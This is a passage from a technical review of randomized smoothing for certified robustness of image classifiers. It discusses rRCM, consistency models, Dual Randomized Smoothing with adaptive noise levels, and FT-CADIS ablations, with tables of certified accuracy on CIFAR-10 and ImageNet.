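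The KL term gives the better trade-off, adding 3.1 points at radius 1.0 while lowering clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Selecting copies adds another 1.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Selection has a larger effect on the ACR, which is consistent with the finding that discarding hard images can raise this average. Applying the KL term to every image makes training fail. The results in the last row look like those of a classifier that gives almost every image the same answer, which would score an ACR of about 0.38 at this noise level.

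### One network instead of a denoiser and a classifier

Denoising also makes certification slower, because every noisy copy has to pass through a large diffusion model. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) introduced the Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM) in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. It keeps the idea of a diffusion path but trains a single network to classify noisy images directly.

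A diffusion model defines a path from every noisy image back to a clean one, and these paths don't cross. Lei and colleagues want their network to give the same representation, the vector it computes before choosing a class, everywhere on a path. In pre-training, they take two neighbouring points on each path and use the loss

−log [ exp(s(a_i, b_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(a_i, b_j)/τ) ].

Here a_i is the representation of image i at the higher noise level, b_i is its representation at the next lower level, s is cosine similarity and τ = 0.2. The sum runs over all images in the batch. In effect, the network has to pick the less noisy version of the same image out of the whole batch. Only a_i receives a gradient, so the representation of the noisier image moves towards that of the less noisy one. Linking each noise level to the next lower one connects the heaviest noise to the clean image.

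Finding the exact path would require a diffusion model. Lei and colleagues instead add the same noise sample to the image at two scales, which only approximates two points on one path.

A network could make all representations agree by giving every image the same one, but the comparison with other images penalizes this with a loss of log 256 ≈ 5.5 in a batch of 256. Lei and colleagues still found that training drifted towards trivial representations, so they added a second loss of the same form that compares two altered versions of each clean image.

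They then fine-tune the network separately for each σ with a loss based on noise-consistency training:

−log F_y(x + δ₁) + η₁ · CE(F(x + δ₁), F(x + δ₂)) + η₂ · H(F(x + δ₁)).

This loss compares two noisy copies directly instead of comparing each with their average. A vision transformer was difficult to train from scratch with it but converged smoothly after pre-training. Lei and colleagues suspect that learning useful features and consistent predictions at the same time is hard for the network.

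They compared certified accuracy and the time to certify one ImageNet image. DensePure (2022) denoises in several steps and takes a majority vote over repeated runs.

| Method | Time per image | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| DensePure | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
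| rRCM | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
| rRCM, deeper network | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

The smaller rRCM network is nearly 40 times as fast as Carlini and colleagues' method and more accurate at every radius. These accuracies come from 500 images, so the differences of one or two points at small radii may be due to chance, but those at large radii are probably real. However, an rRCM user cannot use ready-made classifiers and has to pre-train a new network.

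### Consistency losses and consistency models

The name rRCM is easily confused with consistency models, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023. A consistency model generates images by mapping any point on a diffusion path directly to the clean image at the end, so it can produce an image in one step instead of many. "Consistency" here means that all points on the same path lead to the same image. A consistency loss, by contrast, compares a classifier's predictions.

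Consistency models and rRCM are both trained by comparing outputs at neighbouring noise levels. A consistency model has the clean image as a fixed end point, which prevents it from giving the same output for every input. In rRCM, the end point is a representation that the network is still learning, so it needs the comparison with other images to avoid this.

A consistency model can also serve as the denoiser in a smoothed classifier. *Consistency Purification* (2024) uses one to clean each noisy copy in a single step and fine-tunes it so that the cleaned images stay visually close to the originals.

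### Steadying the choice of noise level

In Dual Randomized Smoothing, with which Sun and colleagues adapt σ to each image, a consistency loss trains the network that chooses σ.

The certificate depends on the system using the same σ for the original and perturbed images, because the usual limit on how fast a vote share can change applies only when σ is fixed. If the classifier labels an image "cat" at σ = 0.25 but "dog" at σ = 1.0, an attacker who gets the system to switch to σ = 1.0 changes the answer, however large the certified radius for "cat" was.

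The final radius is the smaller of R_σ, the certified radius for the choice of σ, and R_c, the certified radius for the label. If R_c is 0.9 and R_σ is 0.3, the system can certify a radius of only 0.3.

Training the network that chooses σ requires a target for each image. Sun and colleagues certify the image at every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies, and convert the radii into a soft label with a softmax. If the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0, the soft label is about (0.14, 0.71, 0.14), which strongly favours 0.5. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give a nearly even label of (0.32, 0.36, 0.32), because a wrong choice would reduce the radius only slightly.

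The noise-consistency loss then makes the choice agree across noisy copies. Its weight on each image is proportional to R_c, since a steady σ is of no use beyond the distance at which the label itself might change. When the copies suggest different values of σ, R_c depends on which one the system uses, and Sun and colleagues tried two versions:

- The weaker weighting uses R_c at the smallest σ that any copy suggests. It risks regularising too little, so that R_σ ends up below R_c and cuts the final radius short.
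- The stronger weighting uses R_c at the largest σ suggested. It aims for a larger R_σ but risks regularising too much, so that the network becomes steady at the expense of choosing the best σ.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network picked the best σ less often with the consistency loss, but R_σ limited the final radius for far fewer images. The stronger weighting worked slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the weaker one on ImageNet, though the two often performed similarly.

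The complete system beats most earlier ways of adapting σ, but a fixed σ is harder to beat. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-σ rows use Carlini and colleagues' method without fine-tuning, while Dual Randomized Smoothing includes fine-tuning.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
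| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

A fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to radius 1.25, even without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, one of the fixed levels beats the adaptive system at every radius reported. A suitable fixed σ is therefore the better choice for a user who knows which radius matters. Dual Randomized Smoothing is more useful when a single system needs reasonable accuracy at both small and large radii.

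It is also slower, taking 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Training requires a lot of computation on ImageNet, where computing the best σ for the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

### The highest certified accuracies and what consistency contributes

The next two tables bring together the best results of these methods, with σ chosen separately for each radius. The first covers CIFAR-10:

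| Method | Test images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise consistency, no denoiser | 10,000 | 68.8% | 58.1% | 46.7% | 36.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 10,000 | 80.3% | about 68% | 54.5% | 39.9% |
| rRCM | 500 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Searched noise | 500 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The FT-CADIS figure at radius 0.5 comes from a shorter training run and 1,000 test images. The second table covers ImageNet:

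| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise consistency, no denoiser | 500 | 50% | 44% | 34% | 24% | 21% |
| rRCM, deeper network | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |
| FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% |
| Searched noise | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% |

FT-CADIS has the best-supported results on ImageNet and, up to radius 1.0, on CIFAR-10. The searched noise has some higher figures, but they come from small samples. Dual Randomized Smoothing, the newest of these methods, does not surpass FT-CADIS on either dataset at the radii in these tables, though other work from 2026 may have done so. At larger radii on CIFAR-10, networks without a denoiser still do better. DRT, a 2022 method that trains an ensemble of networks, reaches 30.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, against 23.5% for FT-CADIS.

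Jang and colleagues also tested how much FT-CADIS gains from using the average prediction as its target. They replaced this target with the true label, which turns the KL term into ordinary adversarial training, and kept everything else the same. They did this once with the worst copy, as in FT-CADIS, and once with the average over all copies. These results are for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5:

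| KL term | Target | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst copy | Average prediction | 0.806 | 40.3% |
| Worst copy | True label | 0.802 | 39.8% |
| Average over copies | Average prediction | 0.792 | 39.7% |
| Average over copies | True label | 0.792 | 39.9% |

The consistency target adds half a point at radius 1.0, or five images, when the loss uses the worst copy, and does not change the ACR when the loss is averaged over copies. The benefit of the KL term in FT-CADIS therefore seems to come almost entirely from the search for difficult images and not from making predictions agree.

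Lei and colleagues use consistency in both stages of training rRCM, but its contribution is harder to judge because their comparisons with other methods also change the architecture and pre-training. In Dual Randomized Smoothing, consistency clearly makes the choice of σ more stable, but its effect on certified accuracy is mixed.
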